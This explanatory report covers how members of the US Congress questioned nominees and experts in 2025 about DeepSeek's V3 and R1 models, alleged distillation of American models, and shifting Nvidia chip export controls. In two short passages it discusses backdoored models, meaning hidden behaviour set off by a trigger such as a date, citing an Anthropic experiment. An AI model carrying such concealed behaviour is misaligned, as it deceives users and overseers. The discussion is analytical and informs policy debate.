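# Congressional questioning on DeepSeek, distillation and AI chip export controls in 2025

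## What DeepSeek released and which chips the United States restricted

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, whose parent is the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released a large language model called V3. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. R1 rivalled leading American systems, and DeepSeek let anyone download it. The company said that training V3 had cost only about $5.6 million. Over the following year members of the US Congress questioned nominees, officials and outside experts about DeepSeek, and a House committee investigated it. They mostly wanted to know whether the company had copied American models, how it had obtained American chips, and whether US export controls on those chips were working.

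On Monday 27 January, a week after the model's release, shares of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, fell by about 17 per cent. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at that time the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. Investors feared that if a good model needed so few chips, demand for chips would fall. In *DeepSeek*, his written testimony to a House Science subcommittee in April 2025, Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the media coverage out of proportion to the technical achievement. He said that users of free chatbots had never before seen a model's reasoning on the screen, and enjoyed it, and that the model's Chinese origin added to the interest. The attention then contributed to the fall in share prices.

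### Four terms

Compute is the amount of calculation available for training or running AI models. Engineers usually measure it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. DeepSeek's own paper, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), reports that V3's full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results.

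Inference is running a trained model to answer requests, and it continues for as long as people use the model. It costs more when there are more users or when answers are longer, as they are with reasoning models.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The technique is routine, and DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 into several smaller models. The dispute in Congress concerned the allegation that DeepSeek had also distilled American models, in violation of their owners' terms of use.

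### V3 and R1

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek published a base version and a chat version. The base version, V3-Base, was only pre-trained, which means it learned to predict the next token over 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It is better at continuing a passage than at answering a question. DeepSeek trained the chat version further on example answers and on feedback. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the chat version roughly level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released earlier in 2024.

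R1 started from V3-Base. DeepSeek's paper on it, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), first describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. Fixed rules then scored each one, mainly on whether the final answer was correct, with a further reward for laying out the reasoning in the required format. What counted in training was how an answer did relative to the other 15:

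$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training makes the model more or less likely to give that answer. If four of the 16 answers are right and each right answer earns one point, the right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. R1-Zero had no worked examples of reasoning to copy, but its answers grew longer, it began to check its own steps, and its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

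R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on a selection of outputs, and then ran a second round of reinforcement learning aimed partly at helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 was built on V3, and the well-known cost figure is for V3. DeepSeek also used an early model of the R1 series to improve the reasoning of V3's chat version, which is why the V3 paper of December 2024 already mentions R1.

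DeepSeek's distance from the American frontier depends on which models are compared. Tim Fist works on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan research group. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), prepared for the same April hearing, he compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and put DeepSeek's most impressive advances about eight months behind. The gap looks smaller on reasoning. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, rates R1 on a par with OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI first showed to the public in September 2024, four months before R1.

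### The weights and the app

People could use R1 in two ways, which carry different risks. DeepSeek published the model's weights, or parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model themselves, modify it or sell a service based on it, without sending any prompts to China. DeepSeek also offered a free chatbot app, which sends whatever the user types to the company's servers. The app quickly topped the download rankings. Fist cited more than 800 million uses in one month, compared with 5 billion for ChatGPT.

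A ban on the app would keep its users' data out of China but would not remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. Running the weights on American servers also keeps users' data out of China, but it does not change what the model learned in training. Fist warned that a developer can give a model a political slant or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), and that nobody has a good way of detecting backdoors. He reported that DeepSeek's chatbot suppressed information on some topics, but he gave no example of a backdoor in DeepSeek's models.

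### The chips and the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on chips. Its rules are based on measurable properties of chips. BIS measures computing power as total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16), according to *BIS Reverses Course*, an explainer from the data-centre company Introl.

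Interconnect bandwidth is how fast chips exchange data, which matters most for large training runs. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads its own memory, which matters most for inference because the chip has to reread the model's active parameters for each new token the model generates.

The table uses the commonly published specifications for the main server version of each chip.

| Nvidia chip | Computing power (H100 = 1) | Interconnect bandwidth | Memory bandwidth | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
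| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 0.3 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | Until late August 2022 |
| H100 | 1 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Never |
| H800 | 1 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | From early 2023 to 23 October 2023 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | From early 2024 to 9 April 2025 |
| H200 | 1 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | Never; first licence in February 2026 |

The controls began in 2022. At the end of August, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required licences for the A100 and the forthcoming H100. The general rule followed on 7 October, and its chip provisions took effect two weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for China if a chip had both an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s and a processing performance of at least 4,800. The bureau would normally refuse the licence. The rule's weakness turned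 out to be that a chip below either threshold could be exported without one.

According to Allen, officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design anything better that complied. Instead, Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s, which slowed the interconnect without reducing processing power, and sold them as the A800. The H800 was the equivalent version of the H100. Former officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem internally by December 2022, but it did not close the loophole until October 2023. Nobody has published exact sales of the two chips, but Nvidia's disclosed sales to China across all products exceeded $9 billion over the twelve months the loophole was open. Chinese companies could lawfully buy H800s in that period, so DeepSeek did not admit to breaking US law when it said it had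 trained V3 on them. Which other chips DeepSeek owned is disputed.

The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), kept the 4,800 threshold for data-centre chips and added lower ones, starting at 1,600, for chips with a high performance density (processing performance divided by the area of the chip). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the rule dropped the interconnect test. BIS wrote in the same document, in a reply to public comments, that it was keeping that test, but the new thresholds are based on processing performance and density. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported that the government told Nvidia on 23 October that the controls applied at once to its most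 powerful data-centre chips, including the A100, A800, H100 and H800.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell within the 2023 rule's limits. Its processing performance of about 2,370 is roughly a seventh of the H100's. But the rule didn't limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. This makes the H20 poor for training a large model from scratch but good for running one. The distinction is less clear for reasoning models, because the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1 requires the model to write a huge number of answers during training.

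On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well. According to the company's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, and the government's stated concern was that the chips might be used in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use.

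In August 2025 the government began to reverse this policy by granting some H20 licences, which brought in only about $60 million, according to Nvidia's next annual report. On 8 December President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 in processing performance and 6,500 GB/s in memory bandwidth. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that shipments of a chip to China would not exceed half of what they had shipped to American customers, and that an independent US laboratory would test the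 chips first.

Nvidia received a small H200 licence in February 2026. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the shipments had stopped. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that the government had issued new export rules the day before, so the January terms may no longer apply.

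### Who in Congress has a say

BIS, not Congress, set these thresholds, under powers Congress gave it in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it can change them without a public comment period. Congress can amend the statute, set BIS's budget and question its leaders, and the Senate can refuse to confirm them.

Several committees share that work. In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles export-control law and the nominees who will run BIS, while the Commerce Committee examines the nominee for commerce secretary, whose department includes BIS. In the House, Foreign Affairs handles export-control bills. The Science Committee oversees federal research and technical standards, and Judiciary deals with intellectual property, which gives it an interest in trade secrets and the copying of models.

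The House Select Committee on China, which the House created in January 2023 to examine American competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), did the most work on DeepSeek. It investigates, holds hearings and publishes recommendations, but it cannot take legislative action on bills. Its members can introduce bills as individuals, and other committees decide whether those bills advance.

### Judging a statement

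The rules changed so often that a statement about them can be right one month and wrong the next. A senator who said in February 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence was correct, but would have been wrong by mid-April. It is fair to compare a member's claim first with what was public on the day the member spoke, and then with the evidence available by December 2026. If a claim fails only the second comparison, it did not hold up, but the member was not careless in making it.

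A leading question is weak evidence of what a member of Congress believes, because members often put a claim to a witness to have it confirmed, denied or explained on the record. The evidence is stronger when the member states the claim outright, repeats it after the witness has answered, or bases a bill or recommendation on it.

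## The first Senate reactions, January to March 2025

On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1 and two days after Nvidia's shares fell, the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Howard Lutnick, President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. Lutnick ran the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald. As secretary he would oversee BIS and therefore the chip controls. The hearing lasted about three hours and was mostly about tariffs, rural broadband and fishing. DeepSeek came up in exchanges with six senators, five of them Republicans, according to Rev's transcript, *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*.

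### What the senators asked

Deb Fischer of Nebraska cited DeepSeek as a reason to re-examine the American position and asked how Lutnick would handle threats from the Chinese Communist Party in technology markets. She did not accuse the company of anything, but Lutnick accused it of relying on Meta's "open platform" and of buying "tons" of Nvidia chips and finding ways around the rules. He said China was free to compete but should "stop using our tools to compete with us".

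Todd Young of Indiana asked about American intellectual property leaking to adversaries, without naming a company. Lutnick brought up DeepSeek, saying it had built its model "dirt cheap" by using what it had "taken from us, stolen from us, or leveraged from us". Those words could describe anything from a crime to an ordinary download. Young answered "Indeed" and moved on to technical standards.

Ted Budd of North Carolina described the model more carefully. He said that DeepSeek had "allegedly" trained it on older chips that complied with export rules, at a fraction of the American cost, and asked how the United States could win. This was close to what DeepSeek had published, although the H800 chips it used were newer than Budd implied, since the H800 is an H100 with a slower interconnect. Lutnick replied that he did not believe DeepSeek had done its work "all above board". "They stole things,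 they broke in, they've taken our IP," he said. He compared export controls without tariffs behind them to whack-a-mole, because China found a new way around each one.

Budd also asked about reverse engineering of American models, and Lutnick talked about Chinese abuse of the US patent and trademark system. Budd then asked whether the hedge fund connected to DeepSeek might have bet against American shares before the crash. Lutnick said he didn't know but agreed it was worth looking at. No public evidence has since supported the idea.

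Eric Schmitt of Missouri was the only person at the hearing to mention distillation. He described it as asking an American model a million questions and essentially copying what its developer had done. He said several times that this was only a possibility, and called it one explanation for DeepSeek's success. His description was good for a single sentence, and his caution suited what was public that day. But he then asked Lutnick about protecting competition from incumbent companies, and Lutnick replied with general remarks on American leadership.

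John Curtis of Utah doubted that the Chinese model was cheaper and better. Lutnick interrupted, "Well, it's easy to be cheaper if you steal it." Curtis said "Right" and asked how to hold China to account. He also called the model "TikTok on steroids", a comparison that fits DeepSeek's app but not the downloadable weights. Lutnick talked about reciprocity and did not address the TikTok comparison. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the only Democrat to name DeepSeek, mentioned it in passing while asking whether Congress should extend its semiconductor subsidies to other technologies.

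No senator asked Lutnick what DeepSeek had stolen, from which company, or what evidence he had. Each senator had only about five minutes, and Lutnick, as a nominee, had no department to investigate for him, but Young and Curtis used some of their time to agree with him.

### Checking Lutnick's claims

Lutnick had some basis for saying that DeepSeek had taken something. The day before the hearing, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had extracted large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Neither company had published its evidence.

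"Stole" is still a loose word for distillation, because the copier gets only the model's answers, not its weights or code. It is unsettled whether this violates a property right as well as the terms of use, partly because OpenAI's terms give users whatever rights OpenAI has in the answers they receive. The public case that DeepSeek distilled American models had become much stronger by December 2026, so this part of Lutnick's charge has held up fairly well.

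Lutnick's claim on 29 January 2025 that DeepSeek "broke in" had no public support when he made it and still had none by December 2026. The phrase describes an intrusion into a company's systems. The later accusations are that DeepSeek's staff used services that American companies offered to customers, and disguised that use. Opening an account under a false name is deceptive, but few listeners would understand "broke in" to mean that.

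His claim about chips is harder to judge because he did not say which chips he meant, and he stated as fact what was only a suspicion at the time. DeepSeek had reported using H800s, which Chinese companies could lawfully buy until October 2023. Lutnick told Fischer that "when we say no, the answer's got to be no", but the US government had not banned H800 sales to China before that date. If any company had found a way around the 2022 rule with the H800, it was Nvidia, not DeepSeek. The claim could still be true of other chips. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the American company Scale AI, had said on CNBC the week before that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, but he offered no proof.

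It is also not obvious how tariffs would have helped. A tariff raises the price of Chinese goods entering the United States, but it does not stop lawful chip sales by Nvidia or unlawful ones by brokers in third countries. It could work only indirectly, if the threat of it persuaded a government to police its own companies.

The remark about Meta was partly accurate but did not describe any wrongdoing. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and DeepSeek used them openly. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six small models, two built on Llama and four on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek trained the common base of V3 and R1 from scratch, so neither is a version of Llama.

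Using published weights is not theft, because the owner has given permission. Meta's licence lets anyone who accepts its terms download Llama, modify it and distribute the result, including commercially. Its conditions include a requirement that very large companies get separate permission. A user who ignores a condition has breached the licence, which is a matter between that user and Meta. DeepSeek may have done so in a small way, because the Llama 3.1 licence requires the name of any derived model to begin with "Llama", and DeepSeek put its own name first.

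When Lutnick said the United States had to "stop helping them", he came close to a separate objection, that American companies should not publish weights that Chinese competitors can use (as secretary he later defended selling China H20 chips). That objection is to Meta's policy, or to the law that permits it. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued two weeks earlier and which was the first to control exports of model weights, exempted published weights.

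### The Warren–Hawley letter

On 3 February Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wrote to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They quoted his line about saying no and agreed with it, but explained DeepSeek's success differently, writing that "DeepSeek is an export control failure." They argued that the 2022 controls left a loophole that let Nvidia keep selling the H800 to China, that the Biden administration was slow to close it, and that Chinese companies stockpiled the chips before the ban.

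This diagnosis is more precise than Lutnick's. It specifies a chip, a rule and a period, so a reader in February 2025 could compare it with DeepSeek's own paper. It also explains how DeepSeek could have obtained powerful chips without stealing or smuggling them. The remedy differs too, because if the problem was a slow regulator, BIS needed to write better rules and update them faster, whatever China did.

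The senators were less exact about the law and the dates. They wrote that DeepSeek "should not have been able to acquire" the chips, which is a reasonable criticism of policy but can suggest that the purchases were illegal. They also wrote that lobbying had delayed the correction "for over a year". The second rule came barely a year after the first, so they were counting from the day BIS published the original. The H800 was on sale for about seven months.

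Several parts of the letter were conjecture:

- **The H100s.** The senators wrote that DeepSeek had "possibly" used H100s as well. Their source was a Bloomberg report of 30 January that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through firms in Singapore. An investigation is a reason for suspicion, not a finding.
- **Smuggling.** They wrote that tens of thousands of restricted chips had reached China through brokers in Singapore and elsewhere. They did not claim that DeepSeek had received any, though a reader could easily come away thinking so.
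- **Lobbying as the cause.** Chipmakers did lobby, and the correction did come late. That doesn't establish that one caused the other. Allen's account, in which officials understood the problem by December 2022, shows that the government lost time but not why.
- **What would have happened otherwise.** Warren and Hawley thought that with prompt and properly enforced controls DeepSeek would "likely" have been unable to train R1 "as effectively".

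Training V3 took just under two months on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s. An A100 has about 0.3 times the computing power of an H800, so by a rough calculation the same number of A100s would have needed about six months. The real time would have been longer, because DeepSeek saved time by using 8-bit arithmetic, which the A100's hardware does not accelerate. A company that had bought A100s before August 2022 could therefore have trained such a model, but more slowly and at greater cost. This fits the senators' cautious wording better than their claim, elsewhere in the letter, that the export-control failure was "beyond dispute".

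The same facts also allow a more favorable view of the controls. If DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it had bought before October 2023, the model shows that the first version of the rule was badly drafted. It provides little evidence about the corrected version, because a ban on new sales takes effect gradually, as the old stock ages and rivals elsewhere buy better chips.

In the letter, the senators asked Lutnick to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for exporting advanced chips to most of the world. They also asked him to restrict the H20, arguing that chips for running models mattered at least as much as chips for training them. They wanted rules requiring exporters to check who their customers really were, and they wanted BIS to add CXMT, a Chinese memory chip maker, to its Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence.

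The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, but in July it assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August it began to issue them. In May 2025 it also announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. In July 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to the head of BIS complaining that this "rescission" had created loopholes. One of them, in a rule on the checks that chip factories must make, was still open.

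### Hawley's decoupling bill

Hawley had already introduced a far broader bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, on 29 January, the day of Lutnick's hearing. It would have banned imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China and exports of American AI to China, starting 180 days after enactment. It would also have barred Americans from conducting AI research with many Chinese institutions and from investing in Chinese AI.

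The import ban mattered most to people who used open weights. Because it covered technology and intellectual property as well as physical goods, someone in the United States who downloaded R1 from DeepSeek could have counted as an importer. The bill used the penalties in the Export Control Reform Act, under which a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The press therefore warned that Americans could go to prison for downloading DeepSeek.

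That reading was possible, but the bill did not define importing, so it was unclear whether the ban covered a copy of R1 that an American website was already hosting. The bill also did not expressly forbid people to keep or run weights they had downloaded before the ban began. The criminal penalties applied only to wilful violations, so someone who did not know where a model came from would have had a defence.

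The ban applied equally to the app and the weights. A hospital running R1 on its own computers sends no data to China, yet it would have lost access to new Chinese models, as would everyone using the app. The export ban could also have applied to American developers. Anyone in China can download weights that Meta publishes, so publishing them might have become an illegal export. This would have dealt with Lutnick's complaint about Meta, but it would also have ended most open releases by American companies.

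The bill also barely addressed the failure that Hawley and Warren described five days later. They wanted to keep American chips out of China, whereas an import ban would mostly have affected Americans who wanted to use Chinese models. The bill did not become law.

### What the nominees put in writing

Senators had until the day after the hearing to send Lutnick further questions, and he had until 1 February to answer. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) contains well over two hundred questions. None mentions DeepSeek or asks Lutnick what he meant by "broke in".

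Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about export controls on AI. Lutnick was much more guarded in his written answers than he had been at the hearing. He would not predict what would happen to the AI Diffusion Rule and referred her to a trade review the president had ordered. Cantwell pointed out that BIS had the same budget as a decade earlier and twice as many licence requests. Lutnick agreed that "proper resourcing" was critical but named no figure. When John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked how he would balance protecting technology with helping American companies compete, Lutnick called it "a central question" and promised to collect views. Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked whether Lutnick would follow the advice of the department's experts, who had written about the benefits of open-source AI. Lutnick cited the president's executive order on AI and did not repeat his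 objection to Meta's open models.

The Senate confirmed Lutnick on 18 February, which was also the date by which Warren and Hawley had asked for a reply.

Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer and the nominee to head BIS, appeared before the Banking Committee on 27 February. Warren had written to him the day before, citing DeepSeek twice as a reason to tighten controls and again urging BIS to restrict the H20 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). But her numbered questions mentioned neither DeepSeek nor the H20, so Kessler did not have to take a position on either.

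Kessler's written answers conceded more than Lutnick's, mostly in general terms. Asked whether the United States had ever failed to use export controls appropriately, and whether there were technologies where it had not been aggressive enough, he answered yes to both and gave no examples. When Warren asked him to commit to updating BIS's semiconductor controls at least once a year, he agreed only that BIS should update them regularly. He also agreed with Lutnick that the United States could use tariffs to press other countries to stop supplying China. He had "concerns" about the AI Diffusion Rule and wanted something less burdensome.

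Kessler promised to look into particular cases but would not prejudge whether the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC had broken US law by making advanced chips with American technology, or whether CXMT belonged on the Entity List. When Warren asked whether a Chinese company that could not buy restricted American software should be able to use it by logging in to a computer in the United States, Kessler said he would review the risks of remote access.

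Kessler answered with an unqualified "No" when Warren asked whether he would ever take a company off the Entity List, or relax controls on a technology such as semiconductors, at the request of China's president, Xi Jinping. Warren also asked him to consider extending Entity List restrictions automatically to a listed company's subsidiaries. BIS, under Kessler, did this in September 2025 for subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade truce between Trump and Xi. Suspending a rule as a concession in a negotiation is not quite the same as doing so at Xi's request, but it is close to what Warren was worried about.

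The committee voted to advance Kessler's nomination on 6 March (Senate Banking Committee, *Banking Committee Advances Key Economic, Financial Regulator Nominees*, 2025). The Senate confirmed him later that month, according to Legis1, a legislative news service.

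## The House Science hearing and the cost of training DeepSeek's models

Senators had raised DeepSeek while questioning nominees about other things, but on 8 April 2025 the Research and Technology subcommittee of the House Science Committee held a hearing specifically on the company, titled "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". It heard four experts from outside government: Greg Allen; Tim Fist; Adam Thierer, who works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank; and Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University.

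### Babin's question

Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, asked whether DeepSeek's cost figures were accurate. Thierer answered that nobody could verify them from public data, according to *Testimony in Review*, an account by his employer, the R Street Institute. When Babin asked where DeepSeek's chips came from, Allen replied that they were American and that DeepSeek had obtained them while US controls were too weak, according to Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarises hearings.

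R Street describes Babin as asking about the figures for R1, but DeepSeek had not published any by then. The well-known $5.6 million figure was for V3. The mistake may not be Babin's, because R Street's account is imprecise (it gives V3 as "B-3" when quoting another member) and the press had often attributed the figure to R1.

Thierer was right about DeepSeek's total spending but too pessimistic about the $5.6 million. DeepSeek had published the calculation behind that number, and Allen set it out for the members in written testimony.

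### Where the $5.6 million comes from

DeepSeek's V3 paper divides the training into stages. Pre-training took 2,664,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips. Another 119,000 went on teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 on post-training, which turned the base version into the chat version. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

$$(2{,}664{,}000 + 119{,}000 + 5{,}000) \times \$2 = 2{,}788{,}000 \times \$2 = \$5{,}576{,}000$$

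DeepSeek used its own cluster, so it did not pay anyone this amount. The $2 hourly rate is a notional rent that stands in for electricity and two months' share of the chips' purchase price. At $3 an hour, the total would have been about $8.4 million, and investors would probably have been just as surprised.

A sceptic should therefore look at the hours, and an outsider can check those roughly. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. With V3's parameter and token counts, this gives:

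$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Spread over 2,664,000 hours, this comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is roughly a third of the H800's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which is ordinary for a large training run. The run was even less demanding than that suggests, because V3 did much of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Anyone can confirm the parameter count from the published weights, but the token count is DeepSeek's own claim, so nobody outside the company could prove the figure in April 2025. It was still quite plausible, and explaining it did not require a secret cluster.

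DeepSeek's own paper said that the figure covers only the final training and excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries, the cost of collecting data, the full price of the chips and the cost of running the finished model for users. Allen told the subcommittee that hundreds of experiments had come before the final run, and that it was unfair to compare DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American companies need. He was slightly wrong to say that the figure omitted post-training. It includes those 5,000 hours of post-training, worth $10,000, but omits the work of producing the examples used in it, some of which came from an early version of R1.

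American developers' costs appear to break down similarly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and unreleased models rather than for the final training of models it released.

### R1's cost and the price of the servers

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, with supplementary material that gave a cost for R1 for the first time. The experimental R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, preparing example answers took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000. Headlines then repeated January's mistake by treating this smaller figure as the full cost of building R1 from scratch.

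Allen cited a much larger figure already in circulation, an estimate by the semiconductor consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5.576 million | Notional rent of H800s for V3's final training | Earlier experiments, salaries, data, R1's training |
| $294,000 | Notional rent of H800s for training R1-Zero and R1, starting from V3-Base | V3-Base itself, earlier experiments, salaries |
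| $1.63 billion | Estimated purchase price of all the servers of DeepSeek and High-Flyer | Buildings, running costs, salaries |

The two rental figures can be added because R1's training started from V3-Base, and they total about $5.9 million. The server figure is a different kind of cost, because a company buys servers once and then uses them for years to run experiments, train several generations of models and answer users. High-Flyer also had a trading business to run. If the two companies had about 60,000 chips, as SemiAnalysis thought, those chips could supply about 526 million GPU-hours a year. V3's final training would have used about 0.5% of that.

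All three numbers can therefore be right. A company with a billion dollars' worth of servers could easily do a $5.6 million training run. A competitor that already had the finished recipe could have repeated the run for roughly that price, though discovering the recipe would have cost more. The SemiAnalysis estimate is the weakest of the three because it relies on anonymous industry sources.

Allen drew this distinction in testimony, but it barely affected how people described the hearing. Patrick, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that the witnesses had warned of China's ability to build cutting-edge systems at a fraction of American companies' cost. The Washington Times (2025) used the same phrase but added that sceptics doubted some of DeepSeek's claims.

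### How surprising the cost was

In a footnote to his written testimony, Fist made a fairer comparison, between V3's final training run and that of a similar American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about eight months older. He concluded that V3 had cost about a tenth as much. He relied on an outside estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took $3.65 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about eleven times V3's total. He calculated that, on H800s, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have needed around 20,000 chips for three months and V3 around 2,000. Anthropic has not published the number of operations, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is consistent with Fist's calculation.

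Fist then pointed out that, across the industry, the cost of developing a model of a given quality falls on average by a factor of about four each year. He took this figure from Epoch AI's research, which had found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, and that the amount of calculation a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. These trends reduce costs by factors of about 2.8 and 1.4 a year, which multiply to about four.

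Fist concluded that V3 "wasn't too far off" this trend. His own numbers suggest a bigger gap than that. Over eight months, a fourfold yearly fall comes to

$$4^{8/12} \approx 2.5$$

so the trend explains a factor of 2.5 and leaves another factor of four, which is a whole extra year of progress. The unexplained part is larger still if both models run on the same chips, as Fist assumed, because cheaper hardware then explains nothing.

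This comparison is uncertain. Epoch put the halving time between 5 and 14 months, the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an estimate, and two models with similar benchmark scores may differ in use. The public trend may also have lagged behind what the best companies could do. Allen said that some of DeepSeek's efficiency methods were new, while American firms already knew others but had not disclosed them, so both kinds looked new to the public. V3 was probably well ahead of the trend, perhaps by a year, which was notable but far short of the hundredfold leap that many people inferred in January.

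It also didn't mean that chips had stopped mattering, an inference Allen called "wrong". Fist quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem was never money but the embargo on high-end chips. If DeepSeek could have done without large numbers of chips, it would have had little reason to complain about the embargo.

The price of using a model has fallen faster than the cost of training one. At R1's launch DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output. OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much, although prices include a profit margin and so don't measure cost directly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question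 in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, a 27-fold drop takes about 15 months, but DeepSeek offered one four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Nobody at the hearing could have known the later figures, but Fist had told the members that a sharp fall in cost was normal in this industry.

### The app and the model

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the subcommittee, was more worried about data than cost. The Washington Times quoted him as saying that DeepSeek's deployment gave the Chinese Communist Party a "backdoor to this sensitive information", meaning the private details people share with AI systems. The concern is fair for DeepSeek's app, but not for R1's weights run on a computer in California.

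Obernolte added that the danger would grow with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or managing money. An agent has access to accounts and files, so a model with harmful behaviour hidden in its weights could do damage wherever its owner runs it. Fist cited an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a certain condition arose, such as a particular date, and then to act differently. The experiment did not involve DeepSeek's models. Fist thought Chinese models probably did not pose an acute threat to national security as long as people used them only in chatbots.

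Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, asked how privacy and censorship risks differed between the app and the model, a distinction missing from Obernolte's warning. According to Nimitz Tech, Allen answered that the app was more vulnerable.

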